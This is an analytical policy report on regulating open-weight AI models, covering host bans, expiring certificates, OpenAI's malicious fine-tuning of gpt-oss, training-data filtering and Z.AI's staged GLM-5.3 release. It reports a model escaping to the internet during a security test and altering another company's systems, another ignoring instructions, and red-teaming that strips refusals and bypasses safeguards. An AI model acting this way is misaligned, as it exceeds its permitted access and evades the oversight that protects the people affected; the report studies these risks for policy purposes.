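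These were reasonable arguments about the models of early 2025. The Bureau promised to monitor the risks and consider action if they grew, but such a review could only have helped with future releases. If the Bureau had decided in 2027 that a model published in 2025 was too dangerous to export, the weights would already have been abroad for two years.

Each stronger open release could also have freed some closed models from the licence requirement, because the Bureau exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one. It did so because nobody has much reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. Developers could also train published weights further without losing the exemption, up to a limit of at least 2×10^25 operations, which is twice the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

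The rule did include an expiry date, but it applied to licences to export advanced AI chips. These would generally last one year, and an exporter that had not shipped the chips by then would need an extension or a new licence. A data centre that had already received its chips could go on using them.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau began rescinding the rule, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*. The Bureau planned to replace the rule but did not say when or with what. The rule had placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, but thirteen months after the rescission began, the Commerce Department restricted access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

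### The 2026 federal review and the White House accord

The voluntary federal review that followed President Trump's June 2026 order took shape in August. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, it examines a model's cybersecurity capabilities before release and covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk.

Hess reported that the exemption applies to open-weight models made by US companies, while MacCarthy understands it to include Chinese models too. The difference matters because many US start-ups build on Chinese models, but the government has kept its text secret.

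The White House has not explained the exemption either. Tech Brew suggests that a review would have little effect if anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards, but that a more likely motive for the exemption is to encourage US companies to publish models that can compete with cheap Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said the administration is "extremely interested" in building up US open source. MacCarthy also partly credits a lobbying campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which began when officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models.

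Competition with China is a coherent reason for the exemption. The argument about safeguards is weaker. Testing a model's safeguards is of limited use if anyone can remove them, but that makes it more important to know what the model can do without them.

MacCarthy illustrates the exemption's effect with Meta's Muse Spark models. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the reports about the review are right, the government might examine a closed version, which Meta can switch off, but not one with published weights, which Meta cannot switch off.

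On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six AI companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole arrangement.

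The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It leaves open the possibility of later laws, and its reported terms do not mention open weights. An auditor could still usefully ask Meta how it decides whether to publish a model. But Meta cannot monitor a copy that somebody else is running, so most of the accord's controls would stop applying once the weights were uploaded.

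### What Italy's order against DeepSeek stopped

Italy's action against DeepSeek in January 2025 shows how much a government can stop by acting against a service when the weights are already public. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just published the weights of its reasoning model R1. It also offered its models through an app and a website, and millions of people downloaded the app within days.

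On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the service how they handled personal data. They replied the next day that they did not operate in Italy and that EU data protection law did not apply to them. They had also removed the app from Italian app stores.

On 30 January 2025, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, found that DeepSeek's app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores but that registered users could still log in through the website. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered both companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), announced that the Garante had blocked DeepSeek and opened an investigation.

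All the Garante's complaints were about the service. The privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of people's data. The companies stored the data in China without the safeguards EU law requires, and they had not appointed a representative in the EU.

The order did not mention R1's weights and was addressed only to the two DeepSeek companies, so Hugging Face did not have to do anything. Under the order, someone in Italy could still download R1 from Hugging Face, and a company in Bologna could still run it on its own server.

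This was not necessarily a failure, because the company in Bologna could use a local copy without sending customer data to China, which was what worried the Garante most. The company would also have its own duties under data protection law, which the Garante could enforce in Italy. But if the complaint had been that R1 helped people write malware, the same order would have done almost nothing to prevent it.

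The order also depended on two companies in China that denied being subject to EU law, which weakened it as a way of stopping the service. The Garante could threaten them with fines and criminal penalties, but it had nobody to deal with inside the EU. Regulators can much more easily reach large hosts that have offices and customers in the regulators' own country.

### The case for acting on hosts

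MacCarthy wants hosts to enforce a ban on any model, open or closed, that fails a compulsory safety assessment. He responds to the objection that bad actors would get the weights anyway by saying that governments also ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images, even though some people break those laws.

The failed withdrawals of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 support him more than they first seem to. Well-known sites kept copies online, but no authority is known to have ordered them to remove anything. Under a ban on hosting, Hugging Face would have had to take down the copies. So while these cases are good evidence of what a developer can achieve alone, they are weak evidence of what a government could achieve through orders to hosts.

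Hosts also have leverage because running a large model takes expensive hardware, which most people rent. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down whatever a customer was using to train or run models, once that customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. This requirement would have applied regardless of who made the model or whether its developer still controlled it. It would not have covered someone renting a single machine, and it did not specify when an operator should shut a customer down, but a legislature could write a broader version.

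There are many hosts to notify. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, can offer a published model to its customers. Still, these are identifiable businesses with a lot to lose, and most would obey a clear legal duty.

Banning hosts from offering a model could therefore remove it from ordinary commercial use. A bank that pays a cloud company to run the model would lose access as soon as the company switched it off. A start-up choosing a model for a new product would not find it in the usual catalogues, and its investors would question a decision to get it elsewhere.

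MacCarthy's comparison with child abuse images is limited, though, because laws against those images typically punish people for possessing them as well as companies for hosting them. A rule that applied only to hosts would let people who already had the weights keep and use them. To prevent that, the government would have to ban possession of a file that people had downloaded lawfully, and then search private computers for it.

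### Private copies, foreign hosts and hidden use

The opposing view is that restrictions mostly move use to places where nobody can supervise it. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects this wherever governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative. Some people would turn to informal channels, others would depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand would shift to providers outside Western regulation. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on an ordinary computer, where no cloud company can see what they do.

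Gomes supports this with evidence from related cases. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips in eight months, despite export controls. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools.

Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but it is much weaker evidence that restrictions make things worse overall. The Gartner figure counts an organisation even if only one employee broke the rule, and it covers public AI tools rather than downloaded weights. Chip smuggling shows that controlled goods get through, but not how many more chips the same buyers would have obtained without controls. All of this evidence is consistent with a ban that cut a model's use by 90% and hid the remaining 10%.

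The comparison with chips also overstates, in one respect, how well host bans work. A smuggler has to buy each chip and get it past customs, whereas one person with a copy of the weights can supply thousands of others at almost no cost.

Foreign hosts probably undermine a ban more than private copies do, at least for ordinary users. Somebody who cannot find a model on Hugging Face can look on ModelScope, a Chinese platform that US law does not easily reach. MacCarthy relies on international cooperation to address this. He notes that the United States and China already work together against child abuse networks and cyber scam centres, and thinks they could agree on narrow dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons. He would also require foreign and domestic models alike to meet US safety rules for access to the US market.

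China might well agree to remove a model that both governments considered dangerous, but it would have much less reason to remove a Chinese model just because its American certificate had expired. Cooperation of this kind would depend on evidence that the model is dangerous, which an expired certificate does not provide.

A ban at US hosts would also affect people in countries with no say in the decision. Research cited by Gomes found that only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the processors AI needs. In much of the rest of the world, downloading a small model and adapting it locally is one of the few ways to use AI without depending on a foreign provider. If the main download sites removed a model, a university in such a country might have to use an unofficial copy that someone could have tampered with.

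Gomes accepts that restriction works better with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. More people would then stay where someone can check their use, although those determined to avoid oversight would still leave. Expiry should work the same way. If a host replaced an expired model with a certified successor that did the same job at a similar price, most customers would have little reason to look for the old one elsewhere.

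Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, which is that anyone who can fine-tune a model can undo its safety training. Researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. MacCarthy draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that open models should face the same rules as closed ones. Neither gives enough weight to the fact that OpenAI can close the account and delete the altered model when it discovers such an attack, while nobody can do this with published weights. That difference is a good reason to be stricter about open models before release.

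### Whether publishing weights is speech

A US law that required a certificate before publication could also face a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment protects speech and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should still include First Amendment protections.

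The argument for treating weights as speech is that researchers publish them to share their work, much as they publish code, and others study and build on them. A case from the 1990s is a partial precedent. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to put encryption source code online. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

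The counterargument is that hardly anyone reads weights. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but a file of several hundred billion numbers conveys very little until a computer runs it. A court could decide that a licensing rule is aimed at what the file does, and treat the rule more like one for a machine.

If weights are speech, expiry would be harder to defend than a single check before release. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the law does not protect the film. An expiring certificate puts the burden on the developer, who must reapply every few years to keep publishing the same file. If the regulator is slow, permission ends even though no one has proved that the law does not protect the file. A legislature could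 reduce the problem by keeping the certificate valid until the regulator had decided and a court had reviewed the decision, but the expiry date would then no longer be firm.

### A safe harbour in exchange for testing

Instead of a ban, the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes offering AI companies antitrust protection in return for publishing open-weight models. The leading companies want this protection from Congress so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, the "safe harbor" would cover only companies that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

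The institute mainly aims to give developers an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because US companies publish weights irregularly, which makes their releases hard to plan around. It also cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones.

A regular release schedule might do more to retire old models than an expiry date. Users who know that a better model will arrive next spring have a reason to move on, and hosts have a reason to stop spending money on the old one. The evaluation would also happen while the company could still decide not to publish. A voluntary bargain would probably raise fewer free-speech problems than a compulsory licence, since a company that disliked the terms could do without the antitrust protection.

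The government could also end a company's antitrust protection if the company broke its promises, but this would not affect the weights it had already published. The bargain also would not bind a company that declined it, or a Chinese developer that had never asked for American antitrust protection. A schedule creates pressure too, because a company that must release a model by June has a reason to hope that the evaluation goes smoothly.

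### Whom a lapse enforced at hosts would reach

If Congress required every host subject to US law to stop offering a model when its certificate expired, the effect would depend on how each user gets the model.

| User | Effect when the certificate expires |
|---|---|
| A business that pays a US company to run the model | Loses access as soon as the company switches it off |
| A business that runs its own copy on rented US servers | Loses access only if the cloud company finds out what it is running, or if it complies voluntarily |
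| A business with its own servers | Keeps the model, but may drop it to satisfy auditors, insurers or customers |
| A newcomer looking for the weights | Has to find a foreign site or an unofficial copy |
| Somebody who has the weights and a suitable computer | No effect |

The law would therefore reach most commercial users and many casual ones. It would work best for very large models, which few people can run at home, but it would become less effective as hardware gets cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of AI hardware falls by about 30% a year. If that continued, equipment that cost $100,000 when a regulator issued a five-year certificate would cost about $17,000 when it expired, and people who once had to rent a server could buy one.

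With an expiry date, anyone who wanted to keep the model would also know years in advance when the official downloads would stop, and could save the file as late as the week before. When a government suddenly orders hosts to remove a model, some people have not yet saved a copy.

Hosts would also have to identify derivatives, often from incomplete records. A host facing fines might remove every model that looked related, including harmless ones, while a derivative with a new name and an empty model card would stay online.

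The people most likely to misuse a model would be among the least affected by the law, because they have the strongest reasons to keep a copy. The law would mostly affect businesses and researchers who follow rules. It would often remove models that nobody had found dangerous, since developers have little reason to renew certificates for old models. Congress could avoid these removals by requiring hosts to remove only models that a regulator had found dangerous, but a regulator could make that finding at any time, whether or not a certificate had expired.

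## Testing before release: OpenAI's gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a language model small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics card. OpenAI would be unable to correct or withdraw the weights after release. Its researchers therefore first trained private copies to be as dangerous as they could make them, to learn what other people could do with the model.

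No government required this test, and OpenAI received no certificate for passing it. It is still a good example of the kind of assessment that a certificate for the release decision would need. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a similar test.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of earlier open models had usually measured how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do by retraining it.

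OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The team attacked the model in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because the model was well short of the danger threshold there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

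They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while answering specialist questions and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, mostly of the kind used in student competitions.

The team compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its danger threshold. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

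### What the tests found

Training made the model much better at biology. It scored one point higher than o3 on a multiple-choice test of practical know-how, but scored lower than o3 on the team's other biology tests. At finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, it also fell short of the team's benchmark, a strong human expert's score of 54%. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528.

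The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models at biology, though often by a small margin. Its true lead is probably smaller, because the team did not give the other models the same hostile training.

Training made little difference to the model's cybersecurity ability. It improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, but within the margin of error. The team also built five simulated computer networks, and no model could complete an attack on any of them without hints. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

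OpenAI calls its threshold for serious danger "High". A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated its hosted ChatGPT agent as High in biology, so the threshold was no longer far off.

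### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test built from procedures not available online.

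METR (2025) describes the limits of this review. OpenAI considered only changes it could make within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to a confidential draft, but says its conclusions did not change.

The main unresolved point was the threshold for classifying a model as High. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement. OpenAI later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. This may be acceptable for a company's own decision, but an outside body could not certify that a model falls below a threshold without knowing what it is.

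OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the imagined one, or people who make a model more dangerous by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result, which others then develop further. This omission is significant because so many people publish derivatives on Hugging Face.

### What a certificate for the release would cover

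One biology test, which required long written answers about biological threats, shows why assessing a model only as released is not enough. The team estimated that human experts would score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above that estimate. A certificate based on the zero score would accurately describe the file OpenAI uploaded but badly understate what an attacker could do with it.

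Under the EU rules for high-risk systems, a notified body assesses a product for its intended purpose. An assessor of published weights would have to consider everything people could make the model do at a realistic cost. Since no assessor can test for unlimited effort, the certificate would need to state its limits:

- the dangerous capabilities tested and the score that counts as too high
- the attacker's assumed skills, money, data and equipment
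- the training methods and tools the assessors tried
- the other models and tools available for comparison
- the date of the tests.

OpenAI published something on each of these points except what score counts as too high. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and should write them down before testing, as medical researchers do with their plans for analysing a trial. That would make it harder to choose convenient assumptions after seeing the results.

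A certificate like this would state what a specified attacker could achieve at the time of testing. It might become a poor guide within a year as training methods improved.

### How long built-in safeguards last

Most models' safeguards do not survive hostile training, which gives assessors more reason to worry about it. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that attackers can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes, using dozens of examples. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the dangerous cybersecurity or biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

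A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They used a list of keywords to find documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two keywords, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, a small AI model rechecked some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

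The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but knew much less about biological threats. They also resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the other defences the researchers tested.

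But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, made it harder for the models to use the supplied text. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

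The fine-tuning attack was also fairly small. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed price of $4 per processor-hour. OpenAI imagined an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars. The experiment is good evidence that filtering works better than earlier defences, but it does not show that a filtered model could withstand a well-funded attacker.

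OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. More hopefully, the team suggests that attackers may not gain much by putting the missing data back.

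Casper and colleagues conclude from these and other studies that results depend on how developers filter and what they remove. Filtering seems to work better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. Whether it can work for cybersecurity is uncertain, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. An assessor should therefore count filtering in a model's favour only after attacking the filtered model itself. Encrypting the weights is a different kind of defence, meant to control who can run the file.

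### The cost of finding a flaw late

A simple calculation shows why assessment matters more before a model's weights are published. Suppose a developer can either host a model or publish its weights, and people would use it for five years. With probability p, someone discovers a serious flaw after one year. The flaw causes harm h per year, and the first year's harm is the same in both cases.

If the model is hosted, the developer switches it off at once and there is little further harm. If the weights are public, people keep using copies for the remaining T years, and the expected further harm is:

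p × h × T

With a 5% chance of a flaw, harm of $200 million a year and four remaining years, the expected harm is $40 million. If a developer hosted the model and took a whole day to switch it off, the expected harm would be about $27,000. A five-year certificate would not reduce the $40 million, because it would expire after the harm had happened.

The formula assumes that harmful use stays constant. If it halved every year after the flaw's discovery, the expected harm would be about $19 million. But people who misuse a model may keep it longer than ordinary users do.

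Publishing weights also has benefits that hosting cannot match. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a phone app that diagnoses cassava disease offline for East African farmers. Users can also keep their data private and adapt a model to their own work. A hospital can rely on a published model because the developer cannot withdraw it.

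If these benefits are worth $12 million a year more than those of a hosted model, or $60 million over five years, then publishing is worth $20 million more than hosting, even after accounting for the risk.

The result also depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If attackers could do three quarters of the harm with another model, publishing this one would add $10 million in expected harm, and its expected benefits would exceed that harm by $50 million.

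Now suppose an assessor tests the model first. The test catches 60% of flawed models but wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and the developer hosts any model that fails. The table shows the expected gain relative to hosting the model from the start, excluding the cost of the test.

| Decision | If no similar model exists | If other models already allow three quarters of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Host the model | $0 | $0 |
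| Publish without a test | $20 million | $50 million |
| Publish only if it passes | $36.5 million | $48.5 million |

If no similar model exists, sound models that pass the test contribute 95% × 90% × $60 million, or $51.3 million. Each flawed model that passes does $800 million of harm and brings $60 million of benefits, so flawed models cost 5% × 40% × $740 million, or $14.8 million. Testing is clearly worthwhile in this case, but it does slightly worse than publishing untested when close substitutes exist.

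These figures are invented, and a possible disaster could outweigh all of them. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw that does $100 billion of harm a year would give an expected loss of $400 million over four years, more than six times the benefits. The case for compulsory assessment is therefore strongest for models that might enable very large harms, and weak for the thousands of small models published every week.

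### Later tools and training methods

One objection is that no test can anticipate what people will learn to do with a model. OpenAI's researchers had only the methods available in 2025, and they acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic. In the cybersecurity tests, the model often failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. Better software for guiding a model through long tasks might fix some of these problems without changing the weights.

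Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Outsiders also keep discovering abilities in published models. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, whose weights were already public, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. An earlier test might have found this ability, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

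This objection is a good reason not to treat a release certificate as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to abandon testing, since a test that misses some dangers can still catch others. An assessor can also allow for future progress by rejecting models close to the threshold. For gpt-oss, this would have meant asking both whether the model was below High in August 2025 and how much better it could become with a year of improved tools. Some developers also release a model in stages to learn more before publishing it in full.

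### Assessors who are too cautious

Regulators may also block too many models. The public would blame them for approving a model that helped cause a disaster, but few people would notice a useful model that never came out. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that governments should block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this level of danger, though he expected one to do so eventually.

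In the example above, if no similar model exists, testing a model before release is better than publishing it untested as long as assessors wrongly reject fewer than about 39% of sound models. If other models already allow three quarters of the harm, that limit falls to about 7%.

Buytaert asks the right two questions, but his standard of evidence is probably too high for the most capable models. The clearest evidence that a model makes catastrophe easier might come from someone using it to cause one. A more reasonable rule would exempt clearly weak models and require developers of the strongest ones to show that theirs stay below a published threshold.

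Any bias in OpenAI's test would have favored release. The company wanted to release gpt-oss, chose the threshold, ran the tests and made the final decision. An independent assessor would have less reason to approve a model, but would need full access to the weights and enough computing power to attack them properly.

### Close substitutes and the gap with closed models

Refusing to publish a model achieves little if attackers can download a similar one. In June 2026, while the US government was restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had caught up enough to make such restrictions pointless.

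In its review of gpt-oss, OpenAI at first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the review, and further tests showed that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. The marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss therefore fell within weeks, although its capabilities had not changed.

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models about three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match earlier scores by closed models. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January.

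The gap in cybersecurity may be somewhat larger. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months. The two groups used different tests, so the later estimate does not mean the gap grew over the summer.

The choice of test can greatly change the measured gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may train their models on material similar to public tests, which would make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

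If the gap is about six months, withholding one of the strongest models would delay public access to its abilities but probably not prevent it. In the earlier example, the expected harm avoided would fall from $40 million to $5 million if another open model with the same dangerous ability appeared six months later. A delay can still be valuable because companies can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders.

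Another model may be just as good at hacking without having the same hidden defect or the same tendency to encourage self-harm. An assessor who finds a flaw specific to one model therefore has good reason to stop its release, even if equally capable models are available.

Comparing each new model only with existing ones also lets danger build up gradually. Suppose assessors approve any model that scores no more than three points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. After ten such releases, the best score could be 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. A release certificate would therefore need an upper limit that does not rise when another developer publishes a stronger model.

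A country could enforce such a limit only on developers within its jurisdiction. If the United States had barred Amazon from publishing Ergo, an attacker could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about 12 weeks closer to the best closed models than Ergo is. A country acting alone can do most about a model that is more dangerous than any already published, and gpt-oss was not such a model.

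## Staged release and later review: GLM-5.3 and Z.AI's framework

GLM-5.3 was probably such a model. Z.AI, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, announced it on 14 August 2026 and warned that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. People could use the model on Z.AI's servers, but the company held back the weights for extra safety testing and published them on 28 August.

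A permission with an end date could have stopped the release during those two weeks. Most of what outsiders discovered about the model came out later, when it was too late to stop the release.

### Two weeks between launch and download

Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking real software flaws. Its predecessor GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 24.4%, and Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, scored 32.2%. The best closed model in the comparison scored 78%.

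Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-equipped group could have tried something similar. A test of GLM-5.2 at its June release would have been a poor guide to what a skilled team could make of it by August.

Z.AI later described the release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. According to the framework, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened hosted access, and released the full weights once the safety evaluations were complete. The source for this account is Z.AI's announcement of 14 August, which came two weeks before the weights came out and so could only describe a plan.

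The first two stages may have overlapped. Van Weelie (2026), in *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3*, reported that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service had access at launch, so the security partners may have had little time alone with the model. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.AI published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still withholding those of the larger one. If Flash shares much of the larger model's hacking ability, the delay provided less protection than it seemed to.

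According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.AI also said that separate systems screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and that it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and other people can undo it.

Z.AI said it added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before publishing the weights, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model's page gives capability scores for GLM-5.3 but no results from that evaluation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what result, if any, would have made Z.AI keep the weights private. The company had announced at launch that it would release the weights in about two weeks, before it could know the evaluation's results.

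### When the power to stop the release ended

No government is known to have required Z.AI to hold an expiring permission for GLM-5.3. If such a permission had expired on 27 August, Z.AI could not lawfully have published the weights the next day. A permission valid until 31 August would have allowed the upload and then lapsed three days later, when other people already had copies of the file. Axios reported that Z.AI acknowledged it would not be able to control how people changed or used the published model.

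The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out, and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite that assessment and add their own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and their comparison of models favours Anthropic's. These success rates matter mainly for unskilled attackers, because skilled ones can train the model to stop refusing.

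At the end of October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Irregular also reported that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). A day later, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation in which GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

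If Z.AI had waited until November, it would have had all four sets of results before deciding. But some testers might not have started without the weights, and Z.AI's own scores had already shown most of the jump in hacking ability. Official tests also normally come late. NIST (2026), which houses CAISI, released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, about a month after the model's release.

Z.AI did keep one kind of control after publication. The licence lets people run, change and redistribute the model, but the largest hosting businesses must pass a security review, on terms Z.AI sets, before any commercial use. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, this applies to companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Approval under a review like this could expire, which would require the biggest cloud companies to reapply, but it would not affect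 smaller hosts or people running their own copies.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework, published in November 2026, covers only open-weight models near the limit of what AI can do in dangerous fields. It sorts them into three zones before release:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm.
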